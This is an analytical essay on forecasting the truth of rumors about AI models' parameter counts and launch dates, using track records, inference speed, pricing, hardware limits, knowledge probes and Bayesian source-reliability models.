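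People had a year longer to learn about V4 and still got its size wrong. Shortly before the launch, Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* gave roughly 1 trillion total parameters and 32 to 37 billion active ones, both too low. The launch date, which Gizchina credits to Reuters citing The Information, was right. *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (Muller, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released a preview on April 24. But the model had already missed two earlier target windows. A source that predicts a new month after each miss will eventually be right, so a stricter table would also count the earlier dates.

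Open-weight models can also give an estimation method a track record. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used 93 of them to test how well a model's size can be inferred from its knowledge of obscure facts. Li left out one model at a time, fitted the curve to the others, and predicted the missing size. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and a factor of three for 86%. The median error was a factor of 1.48, so at least half of the predictions would fail the 20% rule. No leaker has a record nearly as large, though Benjamin and Lawrence's criticisms of Li's scoring apply to this one too.

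A good record on open models may not carry over to closed ones. The table's only correct size came from the gpt-oss files, which leaked because somebody uploaded them early when OpenAI was about to publish them. Developers of closed models don't upload their weights to public sites, so the sizes of GPT-6 Astra and Claude are very unlikely to leak this way.

### What 14 settled claims can show

Five of the 14 settled claims were right, which is 36%. With so few cases, the raw share is a poor estimate of the underlying rate. A source that has been right once out of once has a raw share of 100%, but nobody should be certain about its next claim. A common correction is

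estimated rate = (hits + 1) / (cases + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record. It assumes, before looking at any cases, that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The cases then give each possible rate p a weight proportional to p^hits × (1 − p)^misses, and the formula gives the average of p under those weights. The source with one hit and no misses gets 2/3, or 67%. Cutting off the lowest and highest 5% of the weight leaves a 90% interval. In a spreadsheet, the lower end is BETA.INV(0.05, hits + 1, misses + 1) and the upper end is BETA.INV(0.95, hits + 1, misses + 1).

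| Kind of claim | Right | Wrong | Open | Estimated rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% | 23–77% |
| Date | 1 | 3 | 0 | 33% | 8–66% |
| Size | 1 | 3 | 3 | 33% | 8–66% |
| All | 5 | 9 | 3 | 38% | 19–58% |

These intervals are very wide. For sizes, the data are consistent with anything from one claim in twelve being right to almost two in three. A forecaster would need about 60 settled cases to estimate the share that are right to within 10 percentage points either way.

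The three unresolved claims widen the range further, since anywhere from one to three of the seven claims about size could have been right. The maximum is three rather than four because the two figures for GPT-4 can't both be right.

Existence claims were right more often than claims about size, but this is weak evidence that they are more reliable. Under the weights above, the probability that existence claims have the higher rate of being right is about 75%, up from 50% before any cases were counted. It would fall to about 58% if one existence claim that counted as right had counted as wrong. The same figures apply to claims about dates, which have the same counts as claims about size.

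A better reason to trust existence claims more is that far more people learn that a model is coming than learn its size. The Mythos leak fits this pattern, because the model was quickly confirmed while its size is still unknown. A forecaster can reasonably give existence claims a higher base rate, as long as they are clear that the table contributed little to that decision.

### How the choice of cases and rules affects the rate

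These 13 reports are mostly stories that people still talk about, not a random sample. People tend to remember rumors that were spectacular or ended in embarrassing failure, and to forget accurate leaks about minor model launches. The true hit rate for dull claims may therefore be higher than the table suggests. But forecasters are most likely to need a base rate for spectacular claims, which the table overrepresents.

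The cases also come from very few companies. Nine reports are about OpenAI, three about DeepSeek and one about Google. None are about Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Including Musk's missed dates for Grok would have lowered the score for dates. Most of the confirmed model sizes come from developers that publish weights, so the table has the least evidence about the most secretive companies.

Several of the errors also share a cause. Because R2 did not appear, the February report was wrong about both its existence and its release date, and the April post was wrong about its size. As with copied reports, three errors with one cause carry less information than three independent errors, so the real intervals are wider than those above.

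How claims are scored matters even more, because many reports were partly right. A more generous scorer could drop the one-year deadline, count V4 as the promised R2, and credit the July 2025 report with describing OpenAI's plan correctly. If they also accepted sizes within a factor of two, 10 of the 14 settled claims would be right and the estimated rate would rise from 38% to 69%. None of these choices is absurd, and a forecaster who only needs the order of magnitude of a model's size should use the wider tolerance, since 1 trillion is a useful estimate of 1.6 trillion for that purpose.

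Some claims combine parts that outsiders can check with parts they can't. Before the gpt-oss release, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis posted that OpenAI had used only publicly known components in order to protect its secrets, according to Fortune (2025). The published design does use familiar components, but outsiders can't tell from the weights why OpenAI chose them. Other claims are only partly right. The V4 rumors were right about the million-token context and the Huawei chips, but the table marks the size as wrong. It's best to decide, before the answer is known, which figure will determine the verdict, and to pick the one that the forecast will use.

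### Merger rumors as a comparison

Finance has a much better record of this kind. Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, studied newspaper rumors that one company was about to buy another. They searched a news database for certain words in articles from 2000 to 2011 and followed citations back to the first article on each rumor. This gave them 501 rumors, including any that had since been forgotten. They counted a rumor as accurate if anyone made a public bid for the target within a year, even if the deal later collapsed.

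By that definition, 167 of the rumors (33.3%) were accurate. The small-sample formula gives almost the same figure, with a 90% interval of about 30 to 37%, compared with 19 to 58% for the AI claims.

The result here also depends heavily on how accuracy is defined. The share of rumors that were accurate was 27.5% if the bid had to come within six months and 15.8% if it had to come within one. Only 8.4% named the right buyer and came true within a month. Ahern and Sosyura also point out that a newspaper can correctly report talks that then fail, which their definition counts as an error. The July 2025 report about OpenAI's open model was an error of the same sort.

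Forecasters shouldn't apply the 33% figure to claims about closed models in general. Takeover bids are public, so after a year every rumor in the study could be judged true or false, but claims about parameter counts may never be settled. Merger rumors are most like claims that a model will launch by a certain date. For those, a third is a sensible starting point. It matches the table's estimate, though the agreement doesn't mean much because the table's interval is so wide.

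The signs that a merger rumor was accurate probably apply to AI rumors better than the accuracy rate does. Articles were more likely to be right if they gave a takeover price, discussed possible buyers or described negotiations at an advanced stage. They were less likely to be right if they used many words such as "maybe" and "appears", or if the target was a famous company with a valuable brand. Newspapers have an incentive to print rumors about famous companies even when the evidence is thin, because those rumors attract readers. The same incentive exists for rumors about the next GPT or Claude, so they are probably less reliable than rumors about models that few people are waiting for. About 92% of the merger rumors had anonymous sources, so anonymity alone can't have distinguished accurate rumors from inaccurate ones very well.

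Older journalists, those with a journalism degree and those who specialized in the target's industry were also more accurate, while the newspaper's age, circulation and ownership had no significant effect. That is a reason to record who wrote a story about a closed model as well as who published it. Dennis Berman of the Wall Street Journal had the most first reports, 24, of which 62.5% came true. The small-sample formula gives 62%, with a 90% interval from 46 to 76%. That is clearly better than the average journalist's 37.6%, but showing the difference took 24 settled stories, and no leaker in the AI table has more than a few.

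Investors believed the rumors too readily. On average, the target's share price rose 4.3% more than the market on the day of a rumor, then lost 1.4 points of that gain over the next ten days. Investors could partly tell true rumors from false ones, since prices rose by about 7% for rumors that came true and 3% for those that didn't. Readers of AI rumors have less reason to correct their mistakes because, unlike these investors, they usually have no money at stake and no clear test coming within a year.

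## Testing a claim against speed, price, hardware and the model's knowledge

Four settled claims about model size are far too few to show whether the next one is right. Outsiders can also test a claimed figure by timing the model's output, looking up its price, working out what its developer's chips could have done, and asking the model questions. None of these checks requires trusting the source, but each depends on something the developer keeps secret, such as its chips or its profit margin.

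### Output speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch every parameter involved from memory. Their memory bandwidth, the number of bytes they can fetch per second, therefore limits how fast a model of a given size can write. For a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) on a single chip, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives this formula:

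time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes each one takes up, B is the memory bandwidth, b is the batch size (how many users' requests the chip processes together) and C is the number of operations the chip can do per second. The first term is the time spent fetching parameters, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. Fetching can't take longer than the whole step, so an observed speed sets a limit:

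active parameters ≤ chips × bandwidth / (bytes per parameter × tokens per second)

Suppose Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet on groups of eight Nvidia H100 chips, with one byte per parameter. In late 2024 the model produced about 60 tokens per second, according to Erdil's earlier essay for Epoch AI. One H100 can fetch 3.3 trillion bytes per second from memory, so eight can fetch 26.4 trillion. In the sixtieth of a second that each token takes, they can fetch 440 billion. The model could then have had at most 440 billion active parameters, and a claim that it had 2 trillion would be false.

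Anthropic never published its setup, however, and other plausible setups give very different limits.

| Setup | Most active parameters at 60 tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Eight H100s, one byte per parameter | 440 billion |
| Two bytes per parameter | 220 billion |
| Half a byte per parameter | 880 billion |
| Chips reach only 75% of their rated bandwidth | 330 billion |
| Speculative decoding doubles the speed | 880 billion |
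| Sixteen chips, with no time lost between them | 880 billion |
| Half a byte, speculative decoding and sixteen chips | 3.5 trillion |

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips fetch the large model's parameters once for several tokens. If the large model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, a five-token draft yields (1 − 0.8^5) / (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens per pass. Drafting also takes time, so the real gain is smaller. Erdil calculates that the technique roughly doubles the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost.

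Adding chips helps less than the table suggests, because the chips must exchange results at every layer of the model. Erdil finds that beyond some number of chips, these exchanges take more time than the extra bandwidth saves. Even so, a simple version of his calculation gives GPT-4, with its rumored 1.8 trillion parameters, a top speed of 56 tokens per second on 173 H100s. That is nearly the speed of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though GPT-4 would be four times as large as the eight-chip limit allows.

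Estimating a model's size from its speed also magnifies errors. For dense models spread over many chips, the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's best times for its PaLM models fit this well, at 4 milliseconds for 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. If newer chips make a model twice as fast as a forecaster assumed, the estimate will be a quarter of the true size.

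Speed can show that a claimed size is too large, but not that it is too small, because a company can serve a small model slowly. On an H100, a batch can grow to about 300 requests before the arithmetic takes longer than fetching the model's weights from memory. Beyond that, each extra request slows down all the others, so slow output may only mean that the company is serving many users on each chip.

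Batching also changes which parameters the limit applies to in a mixture of experts, because different requests use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, a batch of 100 requests will use about 96% of the experts. The chips then have to fetch nearly all the parameters, so the limit applies to the total count. But outsiders don't know the batch size, so they can rely on the limit only for active parameters.

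### Price

Batching has an even larger effect on cost, because the parameters are fetched once for all the requests in a batch. The batch size and the company's profit margin are both unknown, and unless a forecaster has some idea of both, a price is compatible with a very wide range of model sizes.

Erdil calculated the cost of serving several models on H100s rented at $2 an hour. At 61 tokens per second, Llama 3.1 405B would cost $1.31 per million tokens and GPT-4, with its rumored architecture, would cost $4.53. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about the same speed, and Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for it. After paying for chips, Anthropic would have kept 91% of that price if Sonnet cost as much to serve as Llama, or 70% if it cost as much as GPT-4. A software company could plausibly have either margin, so a forecaster can't use the price to determine which of the two models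 is closer to Sonnet in size, even though GPT-4 is rumored to be more than four times as large as Llama.

In the December 2024 essay, Erdil guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters. He wrote that a very efficient setup might serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. He chose a much smaller size mainly because he assumed Anthropic charged well above cost.

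Comparing two models from the same company removes some of this uncertainty, if the company uses similar chips and margins for both. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and reached at most 55 tokens per second. Erdil used prices, speeds and a model of serving costs to estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of the original GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate also depends on the rumor that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. If GPT-4 were half that size, an eighth of it would be about 110 billion.

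Price comparisons between models go out of date quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about five to ten per year. Smaller models probably account for part of that drop, and cheaper chips, better software and thinner margins for the rest. A forecaster who estimates a 2026 model's size by comparing its price with a 2024 model's would wrongly attribute the whole difference to size.

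### Chips, time and utilization

The hardware behind a training run limits its compute:

training compute = chips × rated speed × utilization × time

Utilization, the share of their rated speed that chips reach, is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills gaps in its database. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which is rated at 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. Assuming 30% utilization gives 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI also had to assume a number format, which for another model, MedBERT, could change the result by a factor of four.

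This calculation is most useful for rejecting claims that are too high. Suppose an anonymous account posts that a company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilization, the training would take almost eight years. Even at perfect utilization, with a number format that doubles the speed, it would take 19 months. The FLOP figure can only be right if the number or type of chips is wrong.

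Outsiders often know a data center's power supply better than its number of chips. To estimate the number of chips from the power supply, Epoch AI takes the 700 watts that an H100 uses, multiplies by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, and gets about 1,380 watts per chip. The roughly 700 megawatts at xAI's Colossus II would then power about 510,000 H100s, or fewer of a newer chip that uses more power. But Musk described seven models in training there at once, and nobody outside the company knows how it divided the chips among them. The site's total is therefore an upper limit on the chips used there for any one model, and the true number could be a small fraction of it.

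A limit on compute doesn't directly limit a model's size. By the rule of six, a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a model with 500 billion active parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, or one with 1 trillion active parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens.

### Estimating compute from test scores

For some closed models, outsiders don't know which chips were used for training or how long it took. Epoch AI can still estimate training compute from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Its researchers collect scores for models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. They find the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score. They check the method on scores left out of the fit, and combine the compute estimate with anything they know about the developer's chips.

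In early 2025, Epoch AI used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while comparing the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere. It described these estimates as more speculative than most and kept them out of its main dataset. Adding them made no noticeable difference to the trends, so the comparison didn't depend on their accuracy.

The method assumes that the closed model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If a developer has found a better training method, or has distilled a larger model into a smaller one, the estimate will be too high.

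Easy benchmarks give imprecise estimates of a strong model's compute, because the S-shaped curve of score against compute is nearly flat at the top. On an invented benchmark where ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to 88%, going from 50% to 51% takes 5% more compute, but going from 98% to 99% takes 2.2 times the compute. A few mislabeled questions could change the estimate for a strong model by that factor.

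Forecasters also shouldn't use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the estimates are based on those scores. Epoch AI flags these estimates in its database for this reason.

Benchmark scores are an even less reliable guide to a model's size. Li found that at a fixed number of parameters, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about two percentage points per month. At that rate, a model of the same size released a year later would score about 24 points higher.

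### Counting the obscure facts a model knows

Li tested models on obscure facts, reasoning that better training couldn't squeeze these into fewer parameters. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store the year in which a small museum opened. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the number of obscure facts it has stored should indicate its total parameter count. In a mixture-of-experts model, the facts are spread over all the experts, and Li found that total parameters predicted scores much better than active parameters.

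Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes are 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from the capital of Norway to the country where Tadekho Hill is. A language model wrote most of the easy questions. The harder ones came mainly from the database Wikidata and from records of computer scientists, for which the model being tested must name a researcher's field and one piece of their work. Li assigned questions to tiers by giving them to six models of increasing size, from one with 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, the third tier holds questions that the third model answered correctly but the second did not, and the seventh holds questions that none of the six could answer.

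Another language model marked the answers, and Li averaged each model's scores over the seven tiers. Among open-weight models, the average rose in a fairly straight line with the logarithm of size:

score = β + α × log10(total parameters)

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li fitted this line to 89 open-weight models and found that a tenfold increase in size added about 15 percentage points to the score. The formula can be run backward to estimate a closed model's size from its score. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this gave 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion. The figure spread quickly on social media.

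The basic idea has held up well. Li found no significant tendency for newer models to know more of these facts than older ones of the same size. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and tested that result in several ways. It held in every test, but the estimate for GPT-5.5 did not hold up.

### The audit and the revised estimate

Li's original scoring gave a model one point for a correct answer, no points for declining to answer and minus one for a wrong answer. A model that guessed at the hard questions could get a negative score for a whole tier. According to the paper, Li left negative scores unchanged, but the code replaced them with zero.

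The zeros raised the scores of small models more than those of large models, because small models guess wrongly most often. This flattened the fitted line, so the same difference in score implied a larger difference in size. Ten extra percentage points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 with the zeros and by 2.3 without them.

Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most asked about a researcher who shared a name with at least one other published researcher. After removing these questions and the zeros, they got an estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They treated this result as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices, and declined to endorse it as the model's size.

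Their scoring matches what the paper described, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. It fits the open-weight models less well than the original scoring, and its interval is wider. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about 1 trillion parameters, the original scoring gives an estimate of 3.1 trillion and the corrected scoring gives 0.68 trillion. The corrected estimate is closer, but a single model near the top of the range is weak evidence of better accuracy.

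Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, questions and code in about four days, with no outside review. Li then tried other combinations of scoring rules and open models, and the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers. No tier can then have a negative score, so the dispute over zeros disappears. Li also removed 89 faulty questions and used 93 open-weight models. The new line is

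score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(total parameters in billions)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.826, so the logarithm is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159, or 3.67, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters.

| Version | Score for a wrong answer | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | −1, with negative tiers set to zero | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion |
| Audit | −1, with negative tiers kept | 1.5 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion |
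| Revised paper | 0 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

The three intervals overlap between 3.2 and 8.3 trillion, but a forecaster shouldn't treat that overlap as the answer. All three rows use largely the same questions and open-weight models, so their agreement is weak evidence. Each interval also covers only the scatter of models around one line. It doesn't include the risk of choosing the wrong scoring rule, and changing the rule moved the central estimate by a factor of six.

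There are two more reasons to treat the range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters as too narrow. Hardly any of the open-weight models have more than 1 trillion parameters, so the fitted line is mostly extrapolation above that size. Li also excluded some open-weight models before fitting the line, because they refused too many questions or later training had damaged them. Li could identify these models partly because their sizes were public, but nobody can tell whether a closed model should be excluded for the same reasons.

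Li's method is sometimes far off on models of known size. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but the method gives 1.5 trillion. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, and the method gives 2.2 trillion when the model reasons before answering but only 181 billion when it doesn't. Someone who tested both models with reasoning turned off would conclude that Flash was eight times as large as Pro, when it is less than a fifth of Pro's size.

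### Models that decline to answer

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that answers "I don't know" can score lower than one that guesses, because some guesses are right. This lowers the size estimates for Anthropic's models, which decline to answer more often than most. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 percentage points lower, which on Li's line would make it less than a twentieth of 3.7 Sonnet's size. Li attributes most of the score gap to refusals.

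The Claude Opus series has the same problem. Without reasoning, the revised estimates are about 0.89 trillion parameters for Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6, 0.54 trillion for Opus 4.7 and 0.24 trillion for Opus 4.8. The later versions refuse far more questions, which is a simpler explanation for the drop than Anthropic shrinking its best model by a factor of five in two releases. If Li deducts a point for each wrong answer and sets negative tier scores to zero, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 0.54 to 1.2 trillion. The estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, falls from 2.2 trillion, four times the original Opus 4.7 estimate, to the same 1.2 trillion.

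A forecaster should therefore read Li's figures for Claude as rough minimums. The estimate for Opus 4.6 with reasoning fell from 5.3 trillion parameters in the first paper to 1.6 trillion in the revision, with an interval of 0.5 to 5.1 trillion. The revised estimate no longer supports Musk's figure of 5 trillion for Opus, but the interval doesn't exclude it.

### Completing famous texts

In May 2026, Nikolić tried a different way of measuring what a model has memorized. The model is given short fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and has to predict the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect how much a model can store. The test needs no second model to grade the answers, and a model should be less likely to refuse to complete a line of *Hamlet* than to identify an obscure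 researcher.

Nikolić reduced each model's results to a single index and related it to size using 19 dense open-weight models. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. He therefore halved his estimate of a closed model's size to get a cautious minimum. He also found the largest of the dense models that the closed model clearly beats and used its size as a second minimum. His final figure is the higher of the two.

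For a mixture of experts, this gives only a minimum size, because the curve comes from dense models. The minimum was correct for all 16 open-weight mixtures that Nikolić tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so no fixed multiplier can turn it into an estimate. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has 1 trillion parameters, and its minimum was 111 billion.

Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters by this method, and GPT-4o has at least 111 billion. Because these are lower bounds, the method can refute claims that a model is very small, but not claims that it is very large. A developer could also defeat the method by training a model not to recite books.

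For GPT-4o, the estimates agree fairly well. Erdil used speed and price to estimate about 200 billion parameters. Li's revised line gives about 390 billion, with an interval of roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion, and Nikolić's minimum is consistent with both. Together, these estimates make a claim of 20 billion or 5 trillion very hard to believe, but they can't show whether 200 or 400 billion is closer to the true size.

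Li's and Nikolić's estimates agree much less about GPT-3.5-turbo, which the withdrawn CodeFusion paper listed at 20 billion parameters. Its score puts it at about 245 billion on Li's line, with a lower end of 77 billion. Nikolić's curve gives 17 billion, which he halves to a minimum of 9 billion. The listed 20 billion is therefore too low for Li's range but above Nikolić's minimum. OpenAI also updated the model over time, so the version both researchers tested may not be the one the rumor was about.

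### How wrong a claim must be to fail

The width of the interval determines which claims a test can distinguish. Li's revised interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate times 3.2. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is log10(3.2) / 1.645, or about 0.31 orders of magnitude. A forecaster can use this standard deviation to calculate how strongly the result favors a claim that matches the estimate over one that doesn't.

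The DeepSeek results suggest that large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. The last column of the table therefore assumes that for one model in 20, the estimate could fall anywhere within a factor of ten of the true value.

| The other claim differs from the estimate by a factor of | Ratio, bell curve only | Ratio, allowing for big misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
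| 5 | 13 | 11 |
| 10 | 200 | 40 |

A likelihood ratio of 1.6 moves a forecaster from 50% to only 62%, so the test does little to distinguish 2 trillion parameters from 4 trillion. A ratio of 40 would move the forecaster to 98%. As a rule of thumb, tests like these can exclude a claim that is wrong by a factor of ten, but they rarely separate two claims that differ by a factor of two. Even a factor of ten isn't enough when the test is known to err in one direction. If a model refuses many questions, for example, the test tends to underestimate its size, so a low estimate is weak evidence against a large claimed size.

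A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Li and Nikolić both measure memorized text, and they calibrated their methods on some of the same open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B. If a developer replaced much of its web text with synthetic data, both methods would probably underestimate the size of its model. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the two tests would be worth about 1.3 independent ones. A forecaster who has already used one of them would usually learn more by timing the model's output and checking its price, since errors about chips and margins have little to do with what the model has memorized.

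## Putting a probability on the claim and keeping score

A likelihood ratio works well for a yes-or-no claim, but most claims about size give a figure. The forecaster then has to combine a prior range, the claimed figure and some doubt about the source into a new range. The simplest way is to assume that the source either knows the true figure or knows nothing about it.

### A source that either knows or doesn't

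With probability r, the source is informed, and its figure is the true one plus some error. Otherwise the source is uninformed, and its figure has no connection with the truth. The forecaster chooses r from the source's access and record. After seeing a claimed figure c, the forecaster's trust changes from r to

w = r·m(c) / (r·m(c) + (1 − r)·q(c))

Here m(c) is the probability of the figure if the source is informed, and q(c) is its probability if the source is not. The forecaster then gives weight w to the range they would believe if the source were informed and 1 − w to their prior, since an uninformed figure is no reason to change it.

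*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines a yes-or-no version by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. There, a reliable source always tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random, so m is the prior probability of the claim and q is the chance of a random yes. Suppose a claim has a prior of 20% and comes from an account the forecaster considers 50% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable account would make the claim half the time. The probability that the account is reliable falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 29%. But the probability of the claim rises to 43%, because the account would make it 75% of the time if it is true and 25% of the time if it is false.

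Belief in the claim can reasonably rise while trust in the source falls. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) give the example of a work acquaintance emailing to ask for money, a request so unusual that the reader suspects a scam. They proved that someone who lets a message's rarity matter in this way, but otherwise follows standard Bayesian updating, acts as if the message could have come from either the source as described or some other source. People seem to do something similar in practice. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found experimental support for the Bovens–Hartmann model as a description of how people revise their trust.

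However, the formula doesn't provide a value for r. In simulations by Merdes and colleagues, agents who revised their trust after each of ten reports were hardly more accurate than agents who kept it fixed at about two-thirds. Without a record of settled claims, an agent can only check whether reports agree with each other and with what it already believed, and a source's reports can agree with each other and still be wrong.

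### A claim of 5 trillion parameters

Suppose a forecaster's prior for a model's total parameters has a median of 1.5 trillion and a standard deviation of 0.35 on a log10 scale, or a factor of about 2.2. A source claims 5 trillion, and the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the source is informed. The forecaster thinks an informed source would err by about 0.10 on the same scale (a factor of 1.26). Uninformed people would name figures centered on 5 trillion, with a standard deviation of 0.40, because that number is going around.

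The height of a bell curve at distance d from its center is (0.399 / s) × exp(−d² / 2s²), where s is the standard deviation.

1. The claim is log10(5) − log10(1.5), or 0.523, above the prior median. If the source is informed, its figure varies both because the size is uncertain and because the source errs, so s is √(0.35² + 0.10²), or 0.364. That gives m(c) = 0.39.

2. The claim is at the center of the uninformed figures, so q(c) = 0.399 / 0.40, or 1.00.

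3. Trust falls from 50% to (0.5 × 0.39) / (0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5 × 1.00), or 28%.

4. If the source is informed, the estimate should move 0.35² / (0.35² + 0.10²), or 92%, of the way from the prior to the claim on the log scale. That puts it at 4.6 trillion, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 6.6 trillion.

The result puts 28% of the probability near 4.6 trillion and leaves 72% on the original prior. Its average on the log scale is about 2.1 trillion. A higher r would change the result considerably.

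| Initial trust (r) | Trust after the claim (w) | Average on the log scale | Chance of more than 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | – | 1.5 trillion | 19% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 1.7 trillion | 26% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 2.1 trillion | 41% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 3.0 trillion | 67% |

Trust also depends on the figure claimed. With r at 0.5, a claim of 10 trillion would reduce trust to 10%, while a claim of 2 trillion would raise it to 63%, because 2 trillion fits the prior and fewer uninformed people would choose it.

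The weakest input is q(c), because nobody has measured how people make up parameter counts. If uninformed figures had a standard deviation of 0.80 instead of 0.40, trust would fall only to 44%. Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010) address a similar problem in *Data analysis recipes*, where they fit a line to data with a few bad points. They argue that the model has to describe the bad points as well as the good ones. Their description of the bad points is wrong in detail, but they say the benefit comes from having one at all.

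*Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas* (2026) uses a similar mixture for measurements of the hot plasma in a fusion experiment. The method estimates the probability that each reading is bad, and an instrument channel that repeatedly scores badly probably has a fault. A forecaster can likewise record w for each of a source's claims. A run of low values should prompt a closer look, but it doesn't prove the source unreliable, because a source who keeps contradicting a mistaken prior would also get low values.

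### Why one bell curve misleads

Replacing the two-part result with a single bell curve around 2.1 trillion would misstate the probabilities of the sizes that matter most, even if the curve had the same average and overall spread. Such a curve gives a 16% chance that the model has between 3.5 and 6 trillion parameters, while the two-part result gives 29%. It also makes sizes near 2 trillion about one and a half times as probable as sizes near 4.6 trillion, when they should be about half as probable.

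Treating the claim as one very noisy measurement is worse. Averaging it with the prior to get 2.1 trillion would give a standard deviation of about 0.30, narrower than the prior's 0.35, so the forecaster would become more certain after hearing a surprising figure from a source who might know nothing. The correct spread is about 0.37. For later calculations, such as estimating training compute, it's better to keep the prior and the informed range separate and draw from the informed range 28% of the time.

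### Priors that already contain the rumor

The model assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the claim. That is hard to ensure with a famous rumor, because it influences other people's estimates. Suppose the forecaster reads the 5 trillion claim, raises the probability that the AI system has more than 3 trillion parameters from 19% to 41%, and a month later has forgotten why. The same claim then appears on another site. If the forecaster uses 41% and the range behind it as the prior, and trusts the new site at 50%, the result is 71%, even though someone has only repeated the claim.

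The best way to keep a claim from influencing the prior is to write the prior down, with its date and inputs, before looking at the claim. A forecaster who has already seen the claim can rebuild a prior from evidence that came before it or doesn't depend on it, such as prices and speeds.

Prediction market prices are particularly risky priors because traders may already know the rumor or have better information. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that in December 2025 a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. The traders may have been lucky, but if they had inside information, the price already reflected it. A forecaster who started from that price and then updated on the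 same leak would count it twice.

### Silence, "no comment" and denials

A company's silence about a claim is informative only if the company usually corrects false claims, though readers often take a refusal to comment as quiet confirmation. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim about a system's size a 50% chance of being true. If the company declines to comment on 95% of true claims about size and 90% of false ones, its silence should raise that probability only to 51%. If it would instead deny 60% of false claims and never deny a true one, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 1 to 0.4, or 2.5, and should raise the probability to 71%.

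Few companies have made a habit of denying wrong parameter counts, and they have a good reason not to, since a developer that denied every wrong figure would soon reveal the right one. Sam Altman did deny that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, but that figure was absurd enough to embarrass OpenAI if people believed it. OpenAI's silence about the 1.8 trillion figure is therefore only slight evidence for it.

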